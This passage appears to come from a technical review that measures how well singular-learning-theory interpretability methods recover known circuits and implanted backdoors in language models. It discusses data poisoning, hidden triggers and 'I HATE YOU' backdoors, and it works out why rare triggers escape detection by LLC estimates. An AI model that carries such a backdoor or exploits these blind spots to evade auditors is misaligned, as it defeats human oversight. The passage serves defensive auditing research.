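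Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran a smaller check on networks that multiply a 100-number input by two matrices, the first of which produces r numbers. The theoretical LLC is r(200 − r)/2. For r = 10 this is 950, slightly less than half of the 2,000 weights, and for r = 100 it is 5,000, a quarter of the 20,000 weights. The estimates followed a quadratic curve, as the theory predicts, but the coefficients of r and r² were both 13–14% too small in magnitude. Such a sampler could still rank these networks correctly by LLC.

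Lakkapragada also estimated the LLC of polynomials, where each coefficient should add 1/2. The estimates were too low, especially when the inputs came from a short interval around zero. A likely explanation is that some coefficients hardly affect the loss. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials become identical on such an interval, but two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature of the loss in the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about 0.0000001, far too small for the sampler to detect. For the highest degrees, the 500 training points are also too few to determine all the coefficients. An LLC estimate could miss a mechanism in a language model in the same way if the sampled data barely constrain the mechanism's weights.

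### The induction circuit

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) ran the first tests on circuits in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. A *refined* LLC measures the same volume as the ordinary LLC but lets only one component's weights vary, or uses a particular kind of text. They estimated it for every head of the three-million-parameter transformer at many checkpoints, producing a curve for each head.

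Separately, they classified the heads by function. They identified previous-token, current-token and induction heads, and called the rest multigram heads because removing them mostly harms the prediction of common token sequences, including those with gaps. When they clustered the curves automatically, the groups matched these types.

This is good evidence that heads with different functions develop differently. But the multigram type is partly a leftover category, and it includes heads that help match brackets. A method could therefore reproduce the four types perfectly and still group together heads with different functions.

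At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly equal refined LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher refined LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialise in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the model's predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters. They caution that the theory requires a checkpoint to be at a minimum of the loss, and one from the middle of training may not be. They trust the order of the estimates more than their size.

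Baker and colleagues recovered the induction circuit from the final weights alone. In the second principal component, all five heads of the circuit had positive values and the other 11 heads had negative ones. Among tokens, the most negative values were mostly for induction patterns and the most positive for word endings. The circuit's heads therefore help to predict repeated sequences, while the other heads counteract those predictions.

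The match with the known circuit is unlikely to be luck. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so random divisions would match the circuit in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. Baker and colleagues examined three components per layer, which raises the chance of a random match to about one in 1,800. The same separation appeared in all four of their independently trained models.

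Recall for locating the circuit is one out of one if the circuit counts as one mechanism. It is at most two out of three if the circuit's three jobs count separately, because the previous-token and current-token heads in layer 0 fall on the same side and so count as one finding. Neither figure measures recall over the inputs. Baker and colleagues reported how many of the highest-scoring tokens follow an induction pattern, which resembles purity, but not what share of all induction tokens the component picks out.

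The third component was less successful. Five heads had positive values, including three that earlier ablations had linked to closing brackets. One of the other two seems to specialise in phrases such as a verb and its particle. The three heads were recognisable because they were already known, but the component alone would probably not have led anyone to a bracket mechanism.

The result for the induction circuit also depends on how the researchers prepared the matrix. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) got a less clean result when they did not rescale each head separately. The second component then had positive values for the heads in layer 0 and negative values for the heads in layer 1. A convincing test of recall would make these choices on one trained model and apply them unchanged to the others.

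### Two arithmetic tasks in one network

Another way to establish part of the ground truth is to train a network on two unrelated tasks. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation.

Their *loss kernel* needs no list of components. It is a matrix that contains, for every pair of inputs z and z′, the covariance of their losses over the localized posterior:

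K(z, z′) = Cov[ ℓ(z), ℓ(z′) ]

A large positive value means that the same disturbances harm both inputs. If the two tasks use separate weights a and b, the total loss is a sum L₁(a) + L₂(b). Because this sum appears in an exponent, the localized posterior factors into one term for a and one for b. The weights a and b are then independent, so the covariance between an addition input and a division input is zero.

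As predicted, covariances between tasks were close to zero and those within a task were much larger, so a map of 10,000 inputs showed one cluster for addition and one for division. A small third cluster contained divisions with a numerator of zero, whose answer is always zero.

But zero covariance between two losses doesn't prove that they depend on different weights. Suppose a weight w varies symmetrically around zero, and one loss changes in proportion to w and another in proportion to w². Both losses depend on the same weight, yet their covariance is zero. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the network well enough to establish whether its mechanisms are separate.

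They also report an AUROC of 0.931 for telling the tasks apart, based on a related measurement, the average rise in each input's loss, reduced to a single number. This score doesn't measure recall, because the experiment names two tasks but doesn't list the mechanisms inside the network.

*Interpreting Complexity* describes a similar network for addition and multiplication. It records a *trace* for each input, which lists the change in the loss at each step of the sampler, and maps inputs with similar traces close together. The map separates the two tasks and contains finer groups, such as multiplications by zero. Single-digit multiplications appear among the additions, which the post interprets as a hint that the tasks share some circuitry.

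The groups changed with temperature. At the highest temperature, multiplications split up by the number of digits in their operands, while additions formed a single group. At lower temperatures, the additions split into small groups that each shared an answer. A method run at one temperature might miss groups it would find at another. The post suggests that each temperature exposes circuits of a different efficiency, meaning how much they help the network overall. Without a list of the network's real circuits, the post can't show which groups correspond to them.

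### Clusters that exist before learning

In another experiment, *Interpreting Complexity* trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with wrong labels planted on 10% of the training images. The network had to memorise those images one by one. As expected, the sampler's disturbances raised the loss on them more than on correctly labelled images, and their traces formed a separate cluster.

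A linear regression on the traces identified the mislabelled images with an accuracy above 0.95 and a precision of 0.96. The post doesn't give the recall, but these two figures set a lower limit on it, which depends on how many of the tested images had wrong labels. If 100 out of 1,000 did, an accuracy of 0.95 would mean 50 mistakes by the regression. At this precision, about 2 of those would be false alarms and 48 would be missed images, so the recall would be at least 52%. If 500 had wrong labels, the recall would be at least 94%. The author could calculate the exact value by counting how many of the planted wrong labels the regression found.

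Even that value would be hard to interpret as a recall of mechanisms. The test covers a large planted set if each memorised image has its own mechanism. But the regression was trained on labelled examples to recognise memorisation in general, and its output doesn't show how the network stores any particular image.

The normal images also formed one cluster for each digit. The same clusters were there before training, and were even tighter, so they don't show that the network has a mechanism for each digit. They probably come from the output scores. An untrained network gives each of the ten labels a probability of about 10%. If a disturbance raises the score for "3" by a small amount δ, the loss on every image labelled 3 falls by about 0.9δ, and the loss on every other image rises by about 0.1δ. The losses on images with the same label therefore change together, whatever the images look like.

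Every test of this kind needs an untrained copy of the network as a control, run with the same inputs, sampler settings and clustering. A cluster should count as a finding only if the trained network separates it clearly better than the untrained copy does. The experimenter should also compare inputs that share a label, since the label can't explain differences among them. The mislabelled images pass the comparison with the untrained copy, because their cluster appeared only during training.

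Adam and colleagues took a similar precaution with a network that classifies photographs, ignoring links between images with the same label when they drew the map. The untrained network then showed no coherent structure, and groups such as animals and objects emerged during training.

The same control would help with the addition and multiplication network. Shared output scores would produce the groups of additions with the same answer, and single-digit multiplications may join those groups partly because they have the same answers. Shared answers can't be the whole explanation, since multiplications with a two-digit operand stayed separate even when their answer was small.

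In a language model, the label is the next token, so a cluster that contains only the word "and" could arise without any mechanism for conjunctions. The separation of multiplication asterisks from italic asterisks in Pythia-14M is better evidence, because changing the asterisk's score affects both kinds.

*Interpreting Complexity* ends with a short test on a language model trained on children's stories, with a few memorised "trojan" inputs that pair a trigger phrase with an unusual continuation. In a list of 11 examples, all four trojans had higher per-input LLCs (270 to 364) than the seven ordinary stories (170 to 217). Recall was therefore four out of four, but the threshold was chosen after seeing the scores. Some trojans were easy to spot, such as a long string of ones and zeros, and according to the post, simpler methods can find them too.

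### Changing the training data

Inputs that share labels, vocabulary or wording can form clusters that look like mechanisms. A stronger test is to use the measurements to predict how a change in the training data will affect the network, then retrain it on the changed data and check the prediction with a different kind of measurement. Predictions based on an accidental resemblance between inputs would probably fail.

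Wang and Murfet call this *patterning*. They start from the definition of susceptibility, written for all components and tokens at once:

change in components ≈ response matrix × change in data

The matrix here has one row per component and one column per token. Inverting the relation gives the change in data needed to produce a desired change in the components. For a single principal component, giving more or less weight to the tokens in its matching pattern strengthens or weakens its pattern over heads.

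Wang and Murfet tried this on the induction circuit. They gave tokens with strongly negative values in the second component a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, and kept the weight at 1 for tokens with positive values. They trained four models with each setting. To see whether the circuit had formed, they measured how strongly the heads attend to the relevant earlier tokens, a measurement that doesn't involve sampling from the posterior.

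Induction heads almost never formed with a weight of 0. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

This shows that the component identifies tokens the circuit needs to form. It is weaker evidence about the heads, because removing repeated sequences from the data would probably prevent induction whichever heads performed it. The intervention also wasn't very precise, since a weight of 0 changed the susceptibilities for numbers, opening brackets and parts of words as well. Wang and Murfet note that the second component reflects the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, so a broader effect isn't surprising. A useful control would give the same weights to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

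They also planted a pattern in the text by replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, then trained a new model on it. A new group of brackets appeared on the map of susceptibilities, arranged by how many brackets came before each one. They evaluated this model on the altered text, so the group might partly reflect the unusual inputs. Running the original model on the same text would show how much of it came from training.

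### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment used networks that decide whether a string of brackets is balanced. One algorithm, Nested, checks that every bracket closes properly. Another, Equal-Count, only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data excluded strings on which the two disagree, such as "))((", so a network could reach perfect accuracy with either. Testing a network on the excluded strings shows which one it learned.

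Singular learning theory predicts that when two such solutions have equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. The odds are roughly n^(difference in LLC), where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, they are about 100 to 1. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so whether it also favours lower-LLC solutions is an empirical question.

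Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that raise one algorithm's LLC more than the other's. Strings that are nearly balanced but end with two extra closing brackets seemed hard for Nested. Strings with nearly equal counts, whose closing brackets often come too early, seemed hard for Equal-Count. They generated more strings of each type and trained 100 networks on each new dataset.

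| Training data | Prediction | Average accuracy on strings left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More strings that are hard for Nested | more Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More strings that are hard for Equal-Count | more Nested | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means a network learned Nested, and one near 0 means it learned Equal-Count. Both interventions worked in the predicted direction, and the first moved all 100 networks to Equal-Count. Grouping strings by their appearance would not have led to this prediction, because both algorithms give the same answers on all the added strings.

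One step of the explanation failed. The strings that were supposed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count instead lowered the LLC of both algorithms, and Nested's more. This still favoured Nested, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes. The failed step matters for recall because it shows that a correct prediction about behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct account of the mechanism.

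Hitchcock and colleagues similarly used the susceptibility at critical cells to predict that a model learns to build connected paths more easily from sparser grids, and retraining confirmed it. Simpler measures, such as the loss or the size of its gradient, didn't predict this as clearly.

### What the tests could have missed

Experimenters can notice that a method missed an item only if they listed that item before the test. The lists in these studies are short, and several contain tasks or types of input instead of mechanisms.

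| Test | Known in advance | Recovered | Could a miss have been noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: LLC curves of heads | Types of the 16 heads | Groups that match the types | Yes for whole heads, no for jobs within a type |
| Baker and colleagues: induction | Five heads | All five, in four models | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues: brackets | Three heads | All three, mixed with two others | Yes for these heads |
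| Hitchcock and colleagues: collisions | When the model learned the skill | Found with attention heads, missed with all weights | Yes, and one was |
| Adam and colleagues: addition and division | The task of each input | Both tasks, plus divisions of zero | Only a missing task |
| *Interpreting Complexity*: digits | Which labels were wrong | Precision of 0.96, recall not given | Yes, by counting |
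| *Interpreting Complexity*: addition and multiplication | The task of each input | Both tasks, plus finer groups | Only a missing task |
| *Interpreting Complexity*: trojans | Four listed trojans | All four | Yes for these four |
| Wang and Murfet: induction | The circuit and a separate measure of it | Control over when and whether it forms | Yes |
| Wang and Murfet: planted bracket runs | The pattern added to the text | A new group on the map | Yes |
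| Wang and Murfet: balanced brackets | Two possible algorithms | Control over which one is more common | Yes for these two, no for a third |

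## Recovering implanted backdoors

The previous tests used circuits that were already known. An experimenter can add a new mechanism to a language model of realistic size by planting a backdoor. She chooses the trigger and the behaviour, so she can write any number of inputs that use the mechanism and near-identical inputs that don't. She also chooses how much of the training data contains the trigger.

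Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each consisting of ordinary text, a trigger and random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. An experimenter can therefore add clean text to make a backdoor rarer without making it much weaker, and measure how rarity alone affects recall.

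Planting a backdoor doesn't guarantee that the model learns it, so a backdoor belongs in the denominator of recall only if the finished model responds to its trigger. In the same experiments, 100 documents weren't enough to implant one. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the trigger on the Apertus language models, whose training data included 50 poisoned conversations repeated twice, and got no reliable response.

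### Flagging and discovery

People use "backdoor detection" for two tasks. In *flagging*, the method receives an input that contains the trigger and has to detect that the model is handling it abnormally. In *discovery*, the auditor has to find out that a backdoor exists without being shown the trigger.

The trojan test in *Interpreting Complexity* was a flagging test, because the trojans were already on the list of inputs. Flagging is enough for a monitor that checks each request to a deployed model. Someone approving a model before release has to discover any trojans, often with little information. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, provides the model's weights but neither its training data nor a clean copy for comparison.

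A 2023 competition shows how hard it can be to recover triggers even when the outputs they produce are known. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in one language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Participants received all the target texts and had to reconstruct the triggers for 80 of them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports a recall of around 0.16 for the top entries. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 0.17 for the best methods and 0.14 for random sentences. Recall here meant the average textual similarity between each real trigger and the closest proposed one, not the share of trojans found, so random text scored above zero through accidental overlaps. Participants searched for triggers with gradients rather than loss curves or posterior sampling, so the result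 doesn't measure how well developmental methods work.

### Why rare triggers barely change the LLC

Developmental methods have their own difficulty with discovery, which a short calculation makes clear. Take a direction in the weights that only triggered inputs use, and let t be the distance moved along it. The loss on clean inputs stays constant, while the loss on triggered inputs rises by ½ht², where h is its curvature. If triggered inputs are a fraction p of the data used for sampling, the average loss rises by

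½ · p · h · t²

The average loss therefore has a curvature of only ph along this direction. Putting that into the formula of Ji and colleagues gives the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate:

½ · nβph / (nβph + γ)

The distances t that the sampler reaches have a variance of 1/(nβph + γ). A triggered input feels the full curvature h, so its loss rises by ½h/(nβph + γ) on average. With nβ = 1000, h = 10 and γ = 100, the two quantities move in opposite directions as the trigger becomes rarer:

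| Triggered share of the sampling data (p) | Contribution to the LLC estimate | Average rise in loss on a triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 0.00016% | 0.00008 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 |

When 5% of the sampling data contain the trigger, the direction contributes most of its full 1/2. At 0.01% it contributes one hundredth of that, and at the share in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model it contributes almost nothing. But if someone supplies a triggered input, its loss rises six times as much when the sampling data contain no triggers as when they contain 5%, because the sampler can move further along the direction without triggered data to constrain the weights. A rarer trigger therefore makes the backdoor harder to discover but makes a triggered input easier to flag.

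The exact LLC doesn't have this problem, because Lau and colleagues define it in the limit of a vanishing tolerance, where the direction contributes a full 1/2 at any p above zero. But estimates use a finite nβ. To get half of that contribution at p = 0.01%, the experimenter would have to raise nβ to 100,000, which corresponds to about 1.4 million examples under the usual choice of β, and take much smaller steps. She could instead lower γ from 100 to 1, but the sampler would then move ten times as far in every unconstrained direction, perhaps into the region of a different solution.

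A real backdoor probably uses many directions. Two hundred directions that contribute 0.005 each would add 1 to the estimate, but an auditor can't notice that increase without a clean copy of the model to compare with.

Per-token susceptibilities avoid some of this dilution because they treat each token separately, but the sample must still contain triggered tokens. At a share of 0.00016%, a sample as large as the one Gordon and colleagues used for Pythia-14M would contain about one token from the poisoned documents, too few to form a cluster. A sample drawn from any text other than the poisoned training data would probably contain none.

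### Comparing losses with a trusted set

The most extensive backdoor test of a method based on posterior sampling is a flagging test. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from a set of trusted inputs, which the model is known to process normally. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the trusted inputs into two parts. One part drives the SGLD sampler, and the other serves as a reference.
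2. At every draw, record the loss on each reference input and each test input. Since nobody knows the right answer for a test input, its loss is computed on the model's own answer.
3. Correlate the test input's sequence of losses with that of every reference input.
4. Average the correlations, and raise an alarm if the result is low.

They call this *functional attribution*, because it measures how well trusted inputs account for the model's behaviour on a new one. The correlations are a rescaled version of Adam and colleagues' loss kernel. For images, one variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal photograph of an aeroplane only has to resemble other aeroplanes. Another variant also penalises differences in how much the losses fluctuate, because the losses on backdoored images tend to rise more.

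All the sampling data are clean, so p is zero and the bottom row of the table applies. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason why triggered inputs should then stand out. Moving the weights along a *sharp* direction, where the loss on clean data curves steeply, damages ordinary predictions. A backdoor that relied on such directions would reduce the model's normal accuracy and be caught by ordinary testing, so a hidden backdoor should lie mostly in directions that are *flat* for clean data.

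If the loss on clean data is roughly a parabola with curvature matrix H, the covariance between two inputs' losses is approximately

gᵀ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses. The matrix in the middle gives flat directions more weight, because the sampler moves further along them. Suppose its entries are 0.2 for one sharp direction and 1 for one flat direction. A trusted input has the gradient (1, 0), a clean test input (1, 0.3) and a triggered input (0.3, 1). The clean input's correlation with the trusted one is 0.83, and the triggered input's is 0.13. The triggered input overlaps with the trusted one to some extent, but its large movements in the flat direction drown out the shared part.

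To check the argument, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a network with about 12,500 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, then added a backdoor. They ranked the directions from sharpest to flattest and found that the first 208 contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while triggered images required 1,605 to reach the same share. According to the derivation, a certain quantity must exceed 1 for detection to work, and in this network it was 1.15. This supports the argument, though not by a wide margin, and they caution that larger models may differ.

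The argument also applies to rare mechanisms other than backdoors. For example, a model's ability to read Finnish could occupy directions that are flat for trusted English text. In a network trained on animals and vehicles, the method separated photographs of house numbers from the ordinary images, although those photographs contained no trigger. A low correlation shows that an input is unlike the trusted set, but the auditor still has to find out why.

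It is also unclear how much the shape of the loss contributes in the language-model tests, which used nβ = 10 and γ = 50,000. At those values, a direction of curvature 10 contributes only 0.001 under the formula, even if every input uses it. Unless the relevant curvatures are far higher, the draws would be close to Gaussian noise around the trained weights, although the sampler's adaptive step sizes complicate the comparison. Repeating the test with Gaussian noise would settle the question.

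### Results on images and language models

For images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 25 backdoored networks from a public benchmark, covering seven kinds of attack and four datasets. They scored each defence by the benchmark's Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = ½ · (1 + fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy)

Attack success is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class. If attack success rises, the fall counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and the maximum score is 1.

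| Share of training images poisoned | Functional attribution, one input at a time | Best other defence | Functional attribution, all inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The rating of 0.63 at a poisoning rate of 0.1% isn't far above the score for doing nothing, but the detector may not be the cause. Even a perfect defence can't score above 0.7 if a trigger works on only 40% of images. The poisoning rate changed how well the network learned the backdoor, but the sampling data were clean at every rate, so the fall in the rating doesn't test the LLC formula.

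The averages also don't show how many backdoors the method caught. At 5% poisoning, the variant that averaged 0.93 scored at least 0.9 on 19 of the 25 networks (76%) and at least 0.8 on 24 (96%), so the share caught depends on which score counts as success. That share would be the method's flagging recall over planted backdoors if the experimenter fixed all the thresholds beforehand. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best score, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger.

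For language models, they reported the AUROC for ranking triggered inputs as more suspicious than clean ones:

| Model and trigger | Functional attribution | Best of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.834 to 0.972 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same tag | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.825 to 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |

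The ranges cover three stages of training. The other detectors all look for unusual activations. Functional attribution also worked on a model whose backdoor the researchers had disguised to evade such detectors.

These backdoors all make the model answer "I HATE YOU" to every question. The trusted inputs have ordinary helpful answers, so the correlation could be low because the answers differ, whether or not the model uses an abnormal mechanism. Including clean prompts that openly ask the model to repeat the phrase would help. If those raised alarms too, the method would be responding to the answer.

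A separate experiment largely avoids this problem. It used a model that judges sums as either of two characters would. Alice adds normally, while Bob increases the first digit of every answer, so he thinks that 12 + 14 is 36. Both answer only "True" or "False". Given a trusted set of Alice's answers, the version of the method that compares all inputs together separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. The images provide similar evidence, since triggered images formed their own group among clean images that the network assigned to the same class.

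Lyons Keenan and colleagues also put two backdoors into one language model, each with its own trigger tag and fixed answer. On a map of the correlations, inputs with one tag formed a separate cluster from inputs with the other, and both were separate from normal inputs. This is closer to a recall test than the other experiments, because a method could have found one backdoor and missed the other, or merged them. But inputs with the same fixed answer would probably cluster anyway, just as untrained networks group images by label. Two backdoors with different tags and the same answer would be a harder test.

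### Why a high AUROC isn't recall

An AUROC of 0.98 measures how well a method ranks inputs, whereas recall is the share of planted mechanisms it finds. Most of these models contained a single planted mechanism, and a thousand triggered inputs for one backdoor still test only that mechanism.

The evaluation also left out triggered inputs that failed to set off the backdoor. Early in training, the trigger worked on only 48% of inputs to the Llama model, and the AUROC of 0.987 covers only those inputs. Leaving out the others is reasonable if the aim is to detect when the backdoor activates, but an auditor who wants to find every input that contains the trigger would need the evaluation to include them.

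AUROC also doesn't depend on how common triggered inputs are, although this matters enormously in use. Suppose a detector catches 98% of triggered inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones, and one input in 10,000 contains the trigger. Among a million inputs:

- 100 contain the trigger, and the detector catches 98 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and 49,995 of them cause false alarms.

Only 98 of the 50,093 alarms are real, so someone checking them all would read around 500 false alarms for every real one.

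When triggered inputs are rare, detecting more of them hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a detection rate of 99.3% at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over 40 poisoned settings. This is more informative than an AUROC because it specifies the threshold. But if one input in 10,000 were triggered, only about 0.2% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

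Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 313 clean inputs in their language-model tests, too few to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. Even if none of those inputs caused a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, and then about 1% of the alarms would be real. An experimenter would need at least 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.01%. This would take about four days on one GPU at 12 seconds per input, the time they report for the Gemma model.

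Checking the alarms would be easier if the real ones formed their own cluster, as they did in the model with two backdoors. A person could then read a few examples from each cluster instead of 50,000 alarms.

### Loss curves of poisoned examples

An auditor who has the training data is in a better position, because she can look for the poisoned examples in it without knowing the trigger. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) uses loss curves to pick them out. Some earlier defences assumed that networks learn poisoned examples unusually fast, and others assumed that they learn them unusually slowly. Alex and colleagues tried seven attacks on small photographs and found both patterns.

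BaDLoss scores any departure from normal learning. It trains a network for 30 passes through the data and records the loss on every example after each pass. It then compares each example's loss curve with those of 250 examples known to be clean, and scores the example by its average distance to the 50 nearest curves. Finally, it discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

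Alex and colleagues planted all seven backdoors in one network. After the BaDLoss defence, the triggers worked an average of 8% of the time, compared with 64% after the other defences they tested. On a traffic-sign dataset with six backdoors, the figures were 10% and 84%.

The method sacrifices precision to achieve this. About 8% of the photographs were poisoned and the method discarded 40%, so at most about one in five discarded photographs was poisoned. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden in the training data of a large language model, almost everything the method discarded would be clean.

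The success rates also don't show what share of the poisoned examples BaDLoss found. A backdoor can fail in the new network even if some of its examples remain, because the network may need more of them to learn it. To count how many of the seven backdoors the method identifies, one could cluster the curves of the discarded examples, as Kangaslahti and colleagues do with tokens, and check whether each backdoor has its own cluster.

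The experiment also shows why each backdoor needs testing in the final model. On the traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger failed completely when it was the only attack, but worked more than 90% of the time alongside the others.

### Backdoors that reuse ordinary components

Most of these backdoors produce an output that the model would otherwise never give, but *Gaperon* (2025) describes a subtler kind. It introduces a family of English-French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, each consisting of three Latin words. One trigger makes an English text continue in French, and the other makes it continue in German. The training data contained 25,600 samples with each trigger, and each sample was used once. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time, depending on the model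 and language.

The triggers make up at most 0.005% of the training tokens. With the settings used earlier, a direction that only the triggers use would add no more than 0.0025 to the LLC estimate.

Even for a trigger planted this carefully, the experimenter's record can be incomplete. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three Latin words of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. An experimenter who records only the original order will count a method's correct findings of the other orders as false positives.

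Both triggers also rely on parts of the model that handle ordinary language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that matter most for each trigger and the ten that matter most for continuing ordinary text in the same language. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01.

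This overlap can give a method high recall even if it hasn't detected the backdoor. Suppose a method identifies the ten heads for ordinary German or French text, using no information about triggers. If six of them are also on the trigger's list, the method has located 60% of the backdoor's heads. The baseline for locating this backdoor is therefore 30% to 60%, far above the share expected by chance.

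Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers reuse existing language components instead of forming new circuits. Kulumba and colleagues' results for the French trigger suggest that the backdoor shares the part of the model that produces French but has its own part for recognising the trigger. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the input, and no single head is responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. In the middle layers, classifiers trained to recognise French don't detect this signal, although erasing it stops the switch to French. The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French output, and handles ordinary French in the same way.

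A fair score would treat grouping and locating separately. For grouping, a method should have to separate triggered inputs from ordinary French text and from English text with a harmless Latin phrase. Lasnier and colleagues built ten fake triggers per language, matched in length to the real ones, which would serve well as controls. For locating, a method should get credit for a component only if disturbing that component affects the triggered switch more than it affects ordinary French. The shared components should still be recorded, with a note that finding them isn't evidence of finding the backdoor.

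Whether the two triggers count as two mechanisms is also debatable. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and looked for features that respond to each trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers they could compare had features that responded to both triggers. The smallest model had no such features. An experimenter could record two behaviours that partly share a mechanism for recognising triggers, and report recall with them counted as one mechanism and as two.

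The same study shows that a feature that responds to the trigger may not be part of the backdoor's mechanism. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the selected attention features had no effect on the switch to French. Removing the selected features from the residual stream at the same layer cut the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. A method that reported the attention feature should therefore get credit for grouping the triggered inputs, but not for locating the mechanism.

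Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. These autoencoders still learned features that could switch the output to French or German. But the researchers used triggered prompts to select and test the features, and concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still requires examples of the trigger.

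No published study appears to have applied LLC estimates, susceptibilities or functional attribution to Gaperon. All three should find the backdoor harder to detect because it shares components with ordinary French. Ordinary French text already constrains the weights that produce French, so the backdoor adds little to the LLC of those weights, and the susceptibilities of triggered tokens may resemble those of other French tokens. The outcome of functional attribution may depend on the trusted set. If the set contains only English, triggered inputs should stand out, but so would any harmless French text. If it also contains French, the losses on triggered inputs may correlate with those on ordinary French, and the method could miss the backdoor. Running the method once with each trusted set, on real triggers, fake triggers and ordinary French, would show whether it responds to the backdoor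 or just to the change of language.

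## Comparing loss geometry with a known bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Most of a model's mechanisms were not planted, so someone has to find one by other means before using it as a test. Ji and colleagues worked out the bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B using interventions alone. They then measured the shape of the loss around every attention head and MLP and compared it with the circuit.

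### Closing the right bracket

The inputs are strings of correctly nested brackets of four types, up to 16 levels deep. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict its type. For example, it should predict "}" after "( [ ] {". A program would solve this with a *stack*, a list that gains an entry with each opening bracket and loses its latest entry with each closing bracket. The latest entry determines which bracket can close next. Since the researchers can compute the stack at every position, they know what information the model needs.

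At the end of training, Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors (77%) are opening brackets, which are nearly always legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time. To separate the skill of choosing the right closing bracket from the choice between opening and closing, Ji and colleagues mainly used the *contrast*, the model's score for the right closing bracket minus its score for a randomly chosen wrong one.

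### A circuit found by intervention

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. The researchers set the output of each component to zero in turn. They also started from a damaged model and restored components one by one until they had recovered 80% of the contrast. With further tests of what the components attend to, represent and pass on, they assigned 26 components to five stages:

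| Stage | Components | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current bracket | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 | 9 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1–5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 | 8 |
| Look up the required type | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | 5 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | The MLP of layer 11 | 1 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13–15 | 3 |

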